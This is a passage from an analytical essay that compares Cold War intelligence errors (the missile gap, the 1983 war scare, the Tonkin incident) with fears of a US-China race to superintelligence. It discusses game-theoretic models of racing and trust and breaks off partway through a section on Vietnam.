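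In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. The bluff worked because it fitted what the analysts already expected. A footnote to the June 1961 estimate reported that senior Soviet officers had called the claim to have hundreds of missiles "idle talk", but the estimate was still 50 to 100.

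Each armed service had a stake in the estimates of Soviet missile strength. A large Soviet force strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, and the Air Force consistently gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This rivalry does not prove that anyone was dishonest, and the Army and Navy happened to be right. Eisenhower's political opponents also had a reason to prefer a high figure, since they could use it against him.

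The Air Force also made arguments that no evidence could disprove. When searches found nothing, its intelligence chief replied that Soviet secrecy had hidden the missiles. In June 1961 he wrote that if some suspected sites proved to be mistakes, others would "undoubtedly" replace them. In September, with satellite pictures available, he cited the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign that it must have a substantial force. He was inferring capability from intention, although one purpose of counting missiles was to learn what Soviet leaders intended.

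Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, also affected the other agencies. Analysts expected the Soviet Union to build weapons that could reach America because they would have done so themselves. But Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and gave priority to targets nearer home. The September estimate reported 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. The earlier estimates of these had been about right.

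A comparison with American practice could also have corrected the error. According to the CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint, analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and calculated that the forecast Soviet force would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen any sign of these workers. This baffled the analysts, who lowered their forecasts, but not by enough.

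### Belfield's argument about AI

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, wrote his essay for people who work on AI and worry about its dangers. His argument has four premises:

1. Experts and leaders believed that they were in a race against a dangerous rival.
2. The rival was not sprinting.
3. The American sprint made the world more dangerous.
4. AI experts could repeat the mistake, most likely out of fear of a Chinese project.

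He concludes that nobody should advocate or join a sprint unless they are highly confident that a rival has already begun one. He advises people to find out whether there is a race and to distrust demands for secrecy, and he reminds scientists that a sprint cannot succeed without them. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has also compared the AI rivalry to the missile gap. His comparison carries some weight because the Air Force overestimated Soviet missiles more than any other service did.

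There is good evidence that the experts believed in the missile gap. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, and he and a young colleague did not join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield hears the same urgency from people who work on AI risk, some of whom also expect never to need a pension. The evidence is weaker for the country's leaders. Gates denied there was a gap, the Army and Navy dissented, and it remains unclear whether Kennedy believed in the gap or just found it useful against the Republicans. A sprint can evidently go ahead even when many senior people doubt the reason for it.

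When a reader asked Belfield whether Germany and the United States had been in a race until 1942, he agreed that to some extent they had, though neither was yet spending heavily. For most of the Manhattan Project, however, Germany was not racing to build a bomb.

It fits the missile gap less well. Belfield writes that the Soviet Union decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. The September 1961 estimate supports a narrower claim, that Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few of the first missiles while urgently developing better ones. Work on a complex for the new type began at Yur'ya, north-east of Moscow, in the autumn of 1959. By October 1963 American analysts had identified 18 complexes with about 220 launchers, finished or under construction, according to another *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department. Work on all 18 had begun before December 1961. When Gilpatric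 gave his speech, the Soviet Union was far behind but was already building the force that would narrow the gap.

We can only guess whether the sprints made the world more dangerous, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all considered the cost during the war and declined to sprint, and the United States might well have done the same without its scientists' lobbying. The Soviet Union then caught up in four years, helped by secrets stolen from the American project. Belfield suggests that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the great powers might have agreed to control it. But they failed to agree on many other matters in the 1950s, and might have failed on this one too.

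He estimates that the scare brought the missile build-up forward by about five years, which seems too long. The United States first tried to launch an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union succeeded, so its programme predated the scare. The scare mainly affected how many missiles the United States built and how fast. After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

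Some of these weapons made a nuclear war less likely to start by surprise, because missiles on submarines and in hardened silos could survive a first strike, which gave each side less reason to launch early. Other weapons gave leaders less time to decide. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a shorter version of the argument published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, blames the ICBM sprint for hastening a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

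Belfield also believes that the way the Americans revealed the truth made the arms race worse. Gilpatric spoke four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Khrushchev could take the speech as a deliberate humiliation. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, which Belfield calls part of the immediate response. That link is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke. The Soviet build-up also continued when American forces levelled off in the late 1960s, according to Balzer's Strategy Bridge essay. If the American build-up had been the main cause, the Soviet one should have slowed too. A defender of Belfield could answer that the Soviet leaders were still catching up with missiles that the United States had built because of the scare.

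Belfield's last premise is only that AI experts could repeat the mistake, which is hard to deny. In 2024, only two years after he wrote, Congress received a proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Yet scientists today have less power to start or prevent a sprint than Szilard's generation did. Belfield imagined a project costing 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $84 billion a year, that could not begin without their advocacy. But private companies now invest vast sums for commercial reasons, and they would continue even if Beijing turned out to have no interest in superintelligence. That discovery would still weaken the case for a government sprint and for cutting corners in the name of national security.

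### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Several readers objected to Belfield's use of hindsight. In 1942 nobody outside Germany could be sure that Hitler had no bomb programme, and being wrong could have meant a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons. One reader thought the scientists had therefore decided correctly, and Belfield largely agreed. His essay already calls them arguably right given what they knew, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article strengthens this to "surely right".

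The objection can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is sprinting, *L* the harm if it finishes first, and *C* the harm one's own sprint does. If sprinting would prevent *L*, it is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Against Hitler, *L* was so large that even a 10 percent chance could justify the Manhattan Project. This reasoning supports an AI sprint only if the sprint is fairly safe. Someone who believes that a hurried superintelligence could kill everyone must set *C* about as high as *L*, and then a sprint makes sense only if the rival is almost certainly sprinting too. Whether Belfield is right to demand high confidence therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks rushed AI would be, and we can't estimate that danger from the historical cases.

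Belfield's second reply does not rely on hindsight. The Americans eventually learned the truth in both cases and carried on. Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos, and Gilpatric announced faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and a larger production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs in the same speech in which he described American superiority. By then each project had acquired staff, budgets and new purposes. So even a sprint that is reasonable when it begins may continue after the reason for it has gone.

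Another reader pointed out that two cases chosen because they support a conclusion cannot establish a general pattern. States have also underestimated their rivals, and Belfield mentions such cases, but they don't affect his advice. He conceded that the essay would be "quite clearly" inadequate as evidence of a pattern. He had wanted to give readers, especially engineers who know little history, a memorable example of something that can happen, so that they would check. This is a fair defence of a cautionary tale, but it leaves open how much weight the tale should have. The two cases give readers a reason to check whether they are overestimating a rival, but not yet a reason to expect that they are. The bomber gap adds little as a third case, because it involved the same agencies misjudging the same rival as in the missile gap, for similar reasons.

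### Whether better information makes a race safer

Belfield's main remedy is to learn more about the rival by watching for researchers who stop publishing, tracking where computing power is and who uses it, and following government spending. AI progress is harder to count than missiles, and it is easy to fake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can pretend to have made progress and lure others into chasing it, much as Khrushchev did with his boasts.

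Accurate information can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

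Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. A team that leads by *d* can keep its safety level as high as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it chose a higher level, the team behind would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance.

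If neither team knows even its own capability, which could be anything from 0 to 1, then under full enmity both do best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent, because the average lead is one third. The paper's surprising result is that information can make a race more dangerous. In this simple case, though, the whole rise comes from each team learning its own capability. Learning the rival's as well leaves the average at 67 percent, but makes the race safer when the gap is wide and more dangerous when it is narrow.

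Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found the same two opposing effects in a later model. Teams can relax if they discover they are far apart, but may cut back on safety to compete if they discover they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory, as many people imagine it would in a race to superintelligence.

The gap was wide in both of Belfield's historical cases, so the models support his advice for situations like those. But American and Chinese AI systems are only months apart. If both sides believed the lowest estimates of the gap, each might decide it could not spare the time for safety tests. The models also assume that a leader with a comfortable lead will use it to be careful, which the United States did not do in 1961.

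But both models assume that the teams are already racing, whereas Belfield asks whether the rival is racing at all. If only one team is trying to build superintelligence, no competitor can overtake it, and it has no competitive reason to cut safety. Learning that a rival has not started could therefore remove the danger of cutting safety to stay ahead, while measuring a racing rival's progress more exactly might increase it. Evidence that the rival has started would also increase that danger, and states have to use the same spies and satellites to look for either kind of evidence.

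## Mistaking defence for aggression: the spiral of fear and the 1983 war scare

A government that finds out what its rival is building still has to work out why. Soldiers, missiles and data centres look much the same whether their owner plans an attack or fears one. In Robert Jervis's spiral model, two frightened states can each come to see the other as an aggressor. Some writers on AI think the United States' treatment of China could lead to such a spiral.

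### How a rival's fear comes to look like hostility

The spiral depends on a mistake about what the other side knows. A frightened state knows its own weapons are for defence and assumes its rival knows this too. So when the rival arms in response, the state takes this as hostility, though the rival may only be afraid.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this mistake matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is expansionist. An expansionist state would arm with probability 0.9. A defensive state that was frightened would arm with probability 0.6. The rival then arms, and the analyst's belief that it is expansionist becomes:

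(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

A second analyst makes Jervis's mistake. She thinks a defensive state would have nothing to fear from her country, and so would arm with probability only 0.1. Her belief becomes:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

| Belief that the rival is expansionist | Analyst who allows for fear | Analyst who does not |
|---|---|---|
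| At the start | 30% | 30% |
| After the rival arms | 39% | 79% |
| After it arms a second time | 49% | 97% |
| If it holds back instead | 10% | 5% |

The two analysts start with the same belief and see the same weapons, and differ only over how often frightened states arm. Yet after two rounds, one is undecided and the other is almost certain that the state is expansionist. (In reality, a second build-up is weaker evidence than the first, because a state that has armed once is likely to continue whatever its reasons.) For the first analyst, restraint is much more informative than arming, since few expansionists would choose not to arm.

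The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled the spiral as a game in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Some states in his models want only security and will cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. Others would rather exploit a partner, and no state can be sure which kind it faces. A state's trust is the probability it assigns to the other state being security-seeking. It cooperates if its trust is above a threshold, which depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

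The states in Kydd's model understand that others may be afraid of them, so they don't make the mistake Jervis describes. They can still fall into a spiral, because arming always counts somewhat against a rival, but on average their beliefs move towards the truth. In the example above, a rival that is really defensive arms 60 percent of the time and holds back 40 percent. After one round, the analyst who allows for fear will put the chance that this rival is expansionist at 27 percent on average, slightly below the starting figure, while the analyst who doesn't will put it at 49 percent. Kydd therefore regards a long and bitter rivalry as some evidence that at least one side really is expansionist. To use the spiral model against a policy of firmness, a critic has to show that officials failed to allow for the other side's fear.

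### RYaN and Able Archer 83

In the early 1980s the United States was building more accurate missiles and planning a defence against Soviet ones. Soviet leaders feared that the new missiles could destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and that the defence could stop the rest. American Pershing II missiles were due to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983. That March, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

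The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had meanwhile begun a programme called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for such an attack. Its list of warning signs included unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a computer model that combined 40,000 military, political and economic factors and put Soviet power in 1984 at 45 percent of America's. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow could therefore easily mistake reports produced by its own instructions for evidence that an attack was being prepared.

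Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe and NATO eventually resorted to nuclear strikes. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that obtains secret government documents, identifies at least four elements that earlier exercises lacked. NATO staff tested new procedures for releasing the weapons, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. During that autumn's larger series of manoeuvres, 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

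On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft across the force. A month later, American intelligence reported that a second Soviet air army had also been on alert and had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

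These details come from a 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, which appears in an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official history of the period. Perroots knew only about the alert in East Germany when he advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have recommended if he had known the rest.

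### Two American judgements

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They dismissed the Soviet talk of war as propaganda meant to stir up peace movements in the West. They thought the air alert was a counter-exercise, and because it was limited to selected units, they inferred that Moscow did not expect an attack.

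Perroots was still unhappy with this conclusion when he retired, and his protest led to a new review. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. In 1990 it reported that the United States might have unwittingly put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or respond to an attack that they feared the exercise might conceal.

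The board also criticised the analysts' reasoning in 1984. They had taken a limited alert as evidence of calm without specifying what precautions a frightened Soviet Union would have taken. In terms of Bayes' rule, they had not estimated how likely a limited alert would be if the Soviets were afraid. The board described another mistake as "especially grave". Americans knew that they would not start a world war and assumed that the Kremlin knew it too, which is the assumption that drives Jervis's spiral.

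Reagan's own thinking shows traces of the same mistake. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, remembered him considering whether the Soviets reported to be afraid were "paranoid in strange ways" or were pretending, to intimidate the United States. Neither explanation allowed for a sane government that feared what Americans were building. But a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that someone ought to tell the Soviets that nobody intended to attack them, so he had noticed the problem even if he found their fear absurd.

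### Miles's case against the war scare

The historian Simon Miles denies that Soviet leaders expected an attack. *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, which most earlier accounts had not used. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about it "have yet to be taken". The KGB did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered the programme a waste of time.

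The Soviet Union's allies also knew what NATO was doing. An East German report described the scenario in advance and explained that the nuclear part served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels reported no sign of preparations for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence later wrote barely more than a page about Able Archer.

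Miles then looks for the decisions that a real scare would have produced. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was destroyed. But its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons and a disguised attack would have been most likely.

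He traces the story of a near-catastrophe mainly to Gordievsky, who told it in several books. The story rests on a telegram about an alert at American bases. Gordievsky remembered seeing it on 8 or 9 November, but nobody has found a copy.

Miles's evidence is strong on the Soviet leadership. Soviet leaders spent their next meeting on the membership of the Supreme Soviet, and it is hard to believe they would have done so if they had feared a nuclear attack. He also relies on interviews with retired Soviet officers, who had reputations to protect, but intelligence reports written at the time by the KGB's allies support their accounts. Historians have to rely on these allied records because the KGB's own archives remain closed.

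Miles is less persuasive on the armed forces. Gordievsky knew nothing about the air alert, so the evidence for it does not depend on his honesty. Miles accepts that some units went on alert, but considers this a normal response to a large exercise. The State Department's history, published after his article, states that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises. The history calls the reasons unclear. The timing is also less neat than Miles suggests, because the advisory board found that the Soviet air force had suspended nearly all flights until 10 November.

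Kaplan (2021), writing in Slate, concluded from the same newly published documents that the superpowers had come closer to nuclear war than historians had realised. The documents show that Soviet aircraft were at higher readiness than the public knew, but this does not prove that Soviet leaders were considering using them. Most likely, some Soviet commanders took precautions against a small chance of attack, while the leadership never expected one.

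### What the AI argument loses if Miles is right

Able Archer is the spiral model's most frightening example because it seems to show a routine act by one nuclear power almost causing a war with another. If Miles is right, Soviet leaders were not alarmed, even though they could see NATO rehearsing a nuclear war after several months of very bad relations and mutual suspicion. That would be some evidence that rivals can recognise each other's routines even when they assume the worst about each other's plans. It would also mean that 1983 does not support the claim that a misread AI programme could start a war.

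The evidence still supports the slower part of the spiral, and some of the best of it comes from Miles himself, who documents a real Soviet fear of American superiority. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then the head of the KGB, told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough of an advantage to declare checkmate without fighting. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, similarly judged that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate confrontation but were very nervous about the balance of power in five to ten years.

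This is closer to the fear that matters in AI. The belief that the United States was a few years from an advantage China could never overcome would be enough to alarm Beijing, even if nobody there expected an American model to attack soon.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, argues that Reagan's belief that the Soviets had been afraid, whether or not it was correct, helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. McFarlane disagreed, recalling that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength first and negotiate later. If Torigian is right and the belief was mistaken, the war scare is an unusual case in which misjudging a rival made the world safer.

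### How the United States could bring on a Chinese race

Rendall and colleagues apply the slower part of the spiral to AI. They do not think China is racing to superintelligence but warn that it "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold". They trace the idea of a race mainly to Americans and suspect that some of its promoters are deliberately inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and benefit from policies that favour competition, much like the interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats in the past.

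American statements about AI give Beijing plenty to worry about. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a subtler example from an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he wrote might lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States without an equal. An American reader may see a plan to protect democracies, while a Chinese official could see a plan for his own government to collapse as the Soviet one did.

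An American official can describe the chip controls as defensive because they keep advanced computing away from a rival's military. Beijing may see them as an attempt to hold the whole country back permanently. Each side's response could then confirm the other's fears.

This argument holds only if China draws strong conclusions from American behaviour, and the same Bayesian reasoning applies to a Chinese analyst. A president would probably promise to win the AI race whether or not he meant to use AI against China, because the promise is popular at home, so it is weak evidence of American intentions. The controls are better evidence because they reduce American companies' sales. But the United States has also repeatedly loosened them, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. So far, a spiral would require Chinese officials to make Jervis's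 mistake too, by forgetting that Americans might be acting out of fear.

An alarmed Beijing would also have to respond by pursuing superintelligence in particular. It could instead focus on making its own chips, steal American models or press for an agreement. Its push for self-sufficiency in chips fits the spiral model, but it would serve ordinary industry just as well, and it does not show that anyone has decided to race to build superintelligence.

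A more basic objection is that American restraint might make no difference. If superintelligence would let its first owner dominate the world, China has a reason to seek it even if American rhetoric is conciliatory.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman answer this objection by accepting its premises. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care about their survival above everything else. They argue that these beliefs make a race self-defeating, even though they also make it seem necessary.

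On these assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because superintelligence might destroy the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The rival could attack the data centres before the project was finished, or try to steal the research. Successful theft would end the American lead, while a failed attempt would give the rival more reason to use force.

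Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. That is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and thousands of people.
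- The rival might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Even a race without a war could end badly for the winner. A hurried project might lose control of the AI it built, and if it kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country as well. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would be better off if neither built superintelligence than if either won.

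This conclusion changes which game best describes the AI race. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate but only a hare if they go off alone. The table compares the two games, with the American payoff first in each pair. The numbers for the stag hunt come from *The Manhattan Trap*. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that a state gains 12 rather than 2 if it races alone.

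| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | | |
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | |
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 1. In the stag hunt, each country does better by holding back if the other does, so both will hold back if each expects the other to, and both will race if each expects a race. The race in the stag hunt is self-fulfilling, because neither country wants it and each joins only out of fear that the other will.

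### How much trust is enough

The payoffs in the stag hunt also determine how sure the United States must be that China will hold back before doing the same. If the United States holds back and China races, it gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. If it races when China would have held back, it gets 2 instead of 10, a loss of 8. It should therefore hold back as long as the chance that China will do so is above 1/(1 + 8), or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this figure, but they argue that the required level of trust falls as the advantage of mutual restraint grows, so even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement possible.

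The result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 that Katzke and Futerman give a state that holds back alone. They assume that a government regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst thing that could happen to it, yet their table makes this only slightly worse than a race. Suppose the payoff is −50 instead. Holding back while China races would then leave the United States 51 points worse off than racing too, so it should hold back only if the chance of Chinese restraint is above 51/(51 + 8), or 86 percent. If a race would probably end in war or in a system that nobody controls, it would be almost as bad as holding back alone, and the threshold would fall again. The argument for restraint therefore depends less on the type of game than on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race.

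These thresholds, which are the ones in Kydd's theory, can be compared with the two analysts' beliefs if we assume that an expansionist rival always races and a defensive one always holds back. With a threshold of 11 percent, even the analyst who is 79 percent sure that the rival is expansionist should recommend restraint, because the 21 percent chance that it is defensive exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 86 percent, neither analyst should recommend restraint, even before the rival has armed, because their trust that it is defensive begins at only 70 percent. They should do so only if the rival shows restraint, which raises their trust to at least 90 percent.

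*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which American leaders believe they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build because the first risk is smaller. But the 20 percent is a guess about Chinese leaders, who are making a similar guess about the Americans. If each side could persuade the other to lower its estimate below 10 percent, both would stop.

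Katzke and Futerman think inspections could do much to reassure rivals. States often refuse them because an inspector who checks for a forbidden weapon also learns about permitted ones. This problem is worst for technologies that, like most AI, are used throughout an economy and look the same in civilian and military use. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be an exception, since it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. That is harder to believe now than in 2024, because companies build huge data centres to train and run commercial products, and satellite images cannot show which of them might be used to develop superintelligence.

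### If China has already committed itself

Restraint works in the stag hunt only if the other side might also hold back. If the rival will race regardless, the United States gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing in either game. Reassurance would then only give the rival a better chance of winning, as the deterrence model predicts.

American policy in the 1960s is a warning here. In 1967 Defence Secretary McNamara described the nuclear competition as an "action-reaction phenomenon" and hoped that American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint, but the Soviet Union continued to build. The Strategy Bridge reports that General Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet nuclear planner, later said that the Kremlin "strove to achieve superiority". Danilevich was not inclined to exaggerate the conflict, since he is also one of the witnesses Miles cites for the claim that nobody in Moscow expected an attack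 in 1983.

James Schlesinger, a RAND strategist who later became secretary of defence, called the action-reaction model "half-baked". He thought the Soviet Union did respond to American weapons, but slowly, and mostly in ways that suited its own military bureaucracies and budgets. If he was right, a state may arm out of habit as well as fear or ambition. Its weapons are then weaker evidence of its intentions than either side of this debate supposes, and reassurance will do little to stop it from arming. Reassurance would do just as little to stop a Chinese AI programme that ministries and companies wanted for their own reasons.

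Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the firmest position on AI. In 2024 he argued that the United States should compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The country could use part of its lead to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that, for this to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, then either accept American terms or lose a war in which American losses were acceptable. The American government would also have to want the agreement, and they see little sign of this in an administration that talks mainly about dominance.

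Their objections apply most strongly to a sprint. A government can be firm in other ways, such as by protecting its models from theft or keeping its nuclear forces safe from a first strike. These measures would be useful against a committed rival and should worry a frightened one less than a crash programme would. Rendall and colleagues also favour sharing research on how to keep AI under control, as the United States once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the United States would benefit from sharing even if China were racing. An ambitious America would have the same motive to share, so China should not take sharing as strong evidence of goodwill.

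The best policy in the stag hunt seems to be to prepare to race but promise to stop if China stops. But as with the weapons in Jervis's model, China couldn't tell from the preparations alone whether the promise was sincere, because a country that had already decided to race would also need data centres, chips and a protected supply of electricity.

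## Vietnam: misreading what an opponent wants and will endure

A threat works only if it endangers something the rival values more than what the rival would have to give up. In 1965 the United States began bombing North Vietnam, expecting its leaders to abandon the war in the South to save their new industries. They cared more about uniting the country and fought on until they did so in 1975. American officials had already mistaken the Northern government in Hanoi for an arm of a united communist bloc, and in August 1964 they had retaliated for a naval attack that did not happen.

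### A communist bloc or a national revolution

After France's defeat in 1954, a conference at Geneva divided Vietnam until nationwide elections planned for 1956. The South's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, refused, with American support, to hold them. By the early 1960s communist guerrillas, known as the Viet Cong, were fighting his government with help from the North.

Washington thought that far more than Vietnam was at stake. In the policy it adopted in March 1964, it set out the domino theory, predicting that if South Vietnam fell, almost all of Southeast Asia would probably come under communist dominance and the threat to India, Australia and Japan would grow. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part in much of the planning, recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that some key policymakers also believed Beijing was running the war. These policymakers thought they were containing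 China by fighting in Vietnam.

The Vietnamese communists trusted their allies much less than the idea of a communist bloc implied. They had just beaten the French when the Soviet Union and China, which wanted better relations with the West, pressed them to accept the division of their country. One of their former officials later called the resulting Geneva agreement "a disaster for us" (Stanley Karnow, *Never Again*, 1999). China had also ruled Vietnam for about a thousand years. North Vietnam depended on Soviet and Chinese weapons, so the idea of a bloc had some basis, but a state can take an ally's weapons without sharing its aims.

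In June 1964, about ten weeks after the domino theory became official policy, Johnson asked the CIA's Board of National Estimates whether it was right. No one had asked the analysts before then. The board answered that, with the possible exception of Cambodia, no other country in the region was likely to fall quickly to communism if South Vietnam and Laos did. The answer had no effect in 1964, though events after 1975 bore it out.

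### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

Nobody disputes that North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in international waters on 2 August 1964 (U.S. Naval Institute, *Truth About Tonkin*, 2008). The ship was collecting intelligence along the coast. On the night of 30–31 July, South Vietnamese commandos in a secret American-run programme, OPLAN 34A, had shelled two islands in the area.

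The two operations had separate commanders, and the crew of the *Maddox* apparently did not know about the specific raids. But anyone watching from the shore could easily have thought the destroyer and the commandos were working together. On the morning of 2 August, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned American commands that the raids might make North Vietnam react more severely to the patrol, but it did not send the warning to the *Maddox*.

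On the night of 4 August, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot overhead, saw "nothing but black sea and American firepower", and within hours the patrol's commander reported doubts about the attack. The administration relied instead on intercepted North Vietnamese messages, which seemed to confirm it.

In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, the NSA historian Robert Hanyok re-examined those intercepts. The agency's official version had used 15 intelligence reports, but Hanyok found 122 relevant ones. They showed that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. NSA staff had combined two unrelated messages into one translation, which became the administration's main proof of an attack. They had also left nearly 90 percent of the relevant material out of their summaries. Hanyok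 believes they were trying to support the Navy's claim and does not accuse them of inventing evidence. In a reply, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), an NSA official disputes other parts of Hanyok's article but finds his case against a second attack convincing.

Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam at once. On 7 August Congress authorised him to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks and prevent further aggression. The vote was 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate.

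The error probably affected the timing of the war more than the decision to fight it. Officials had been planning to bomb the North since the spring. Ford's later article, *Revisiting Vietnam*, describes the Tonkin incident as the provocation they needed to justify a policy change they had already decided on. Better intelligence on 4 August would have delayed Johnson's resolution, but it would not have changed his advisers' belief that bombing could make Hanoi back down.

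### The theory of graduated pressure

That belief rested on a theory of how Hanoi would reason. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, put the case early in 1964. Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, "has an industrial complex to protect", he wrote, and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose. The United States could therefore proceed in steps:

1. It would begin with limited attacks, so that most of what Hanoi valued remained unharmed.
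2. Hanoi would see that worse attacks would follow.
3. It would decide that the war in the South was not worth the expected damage.
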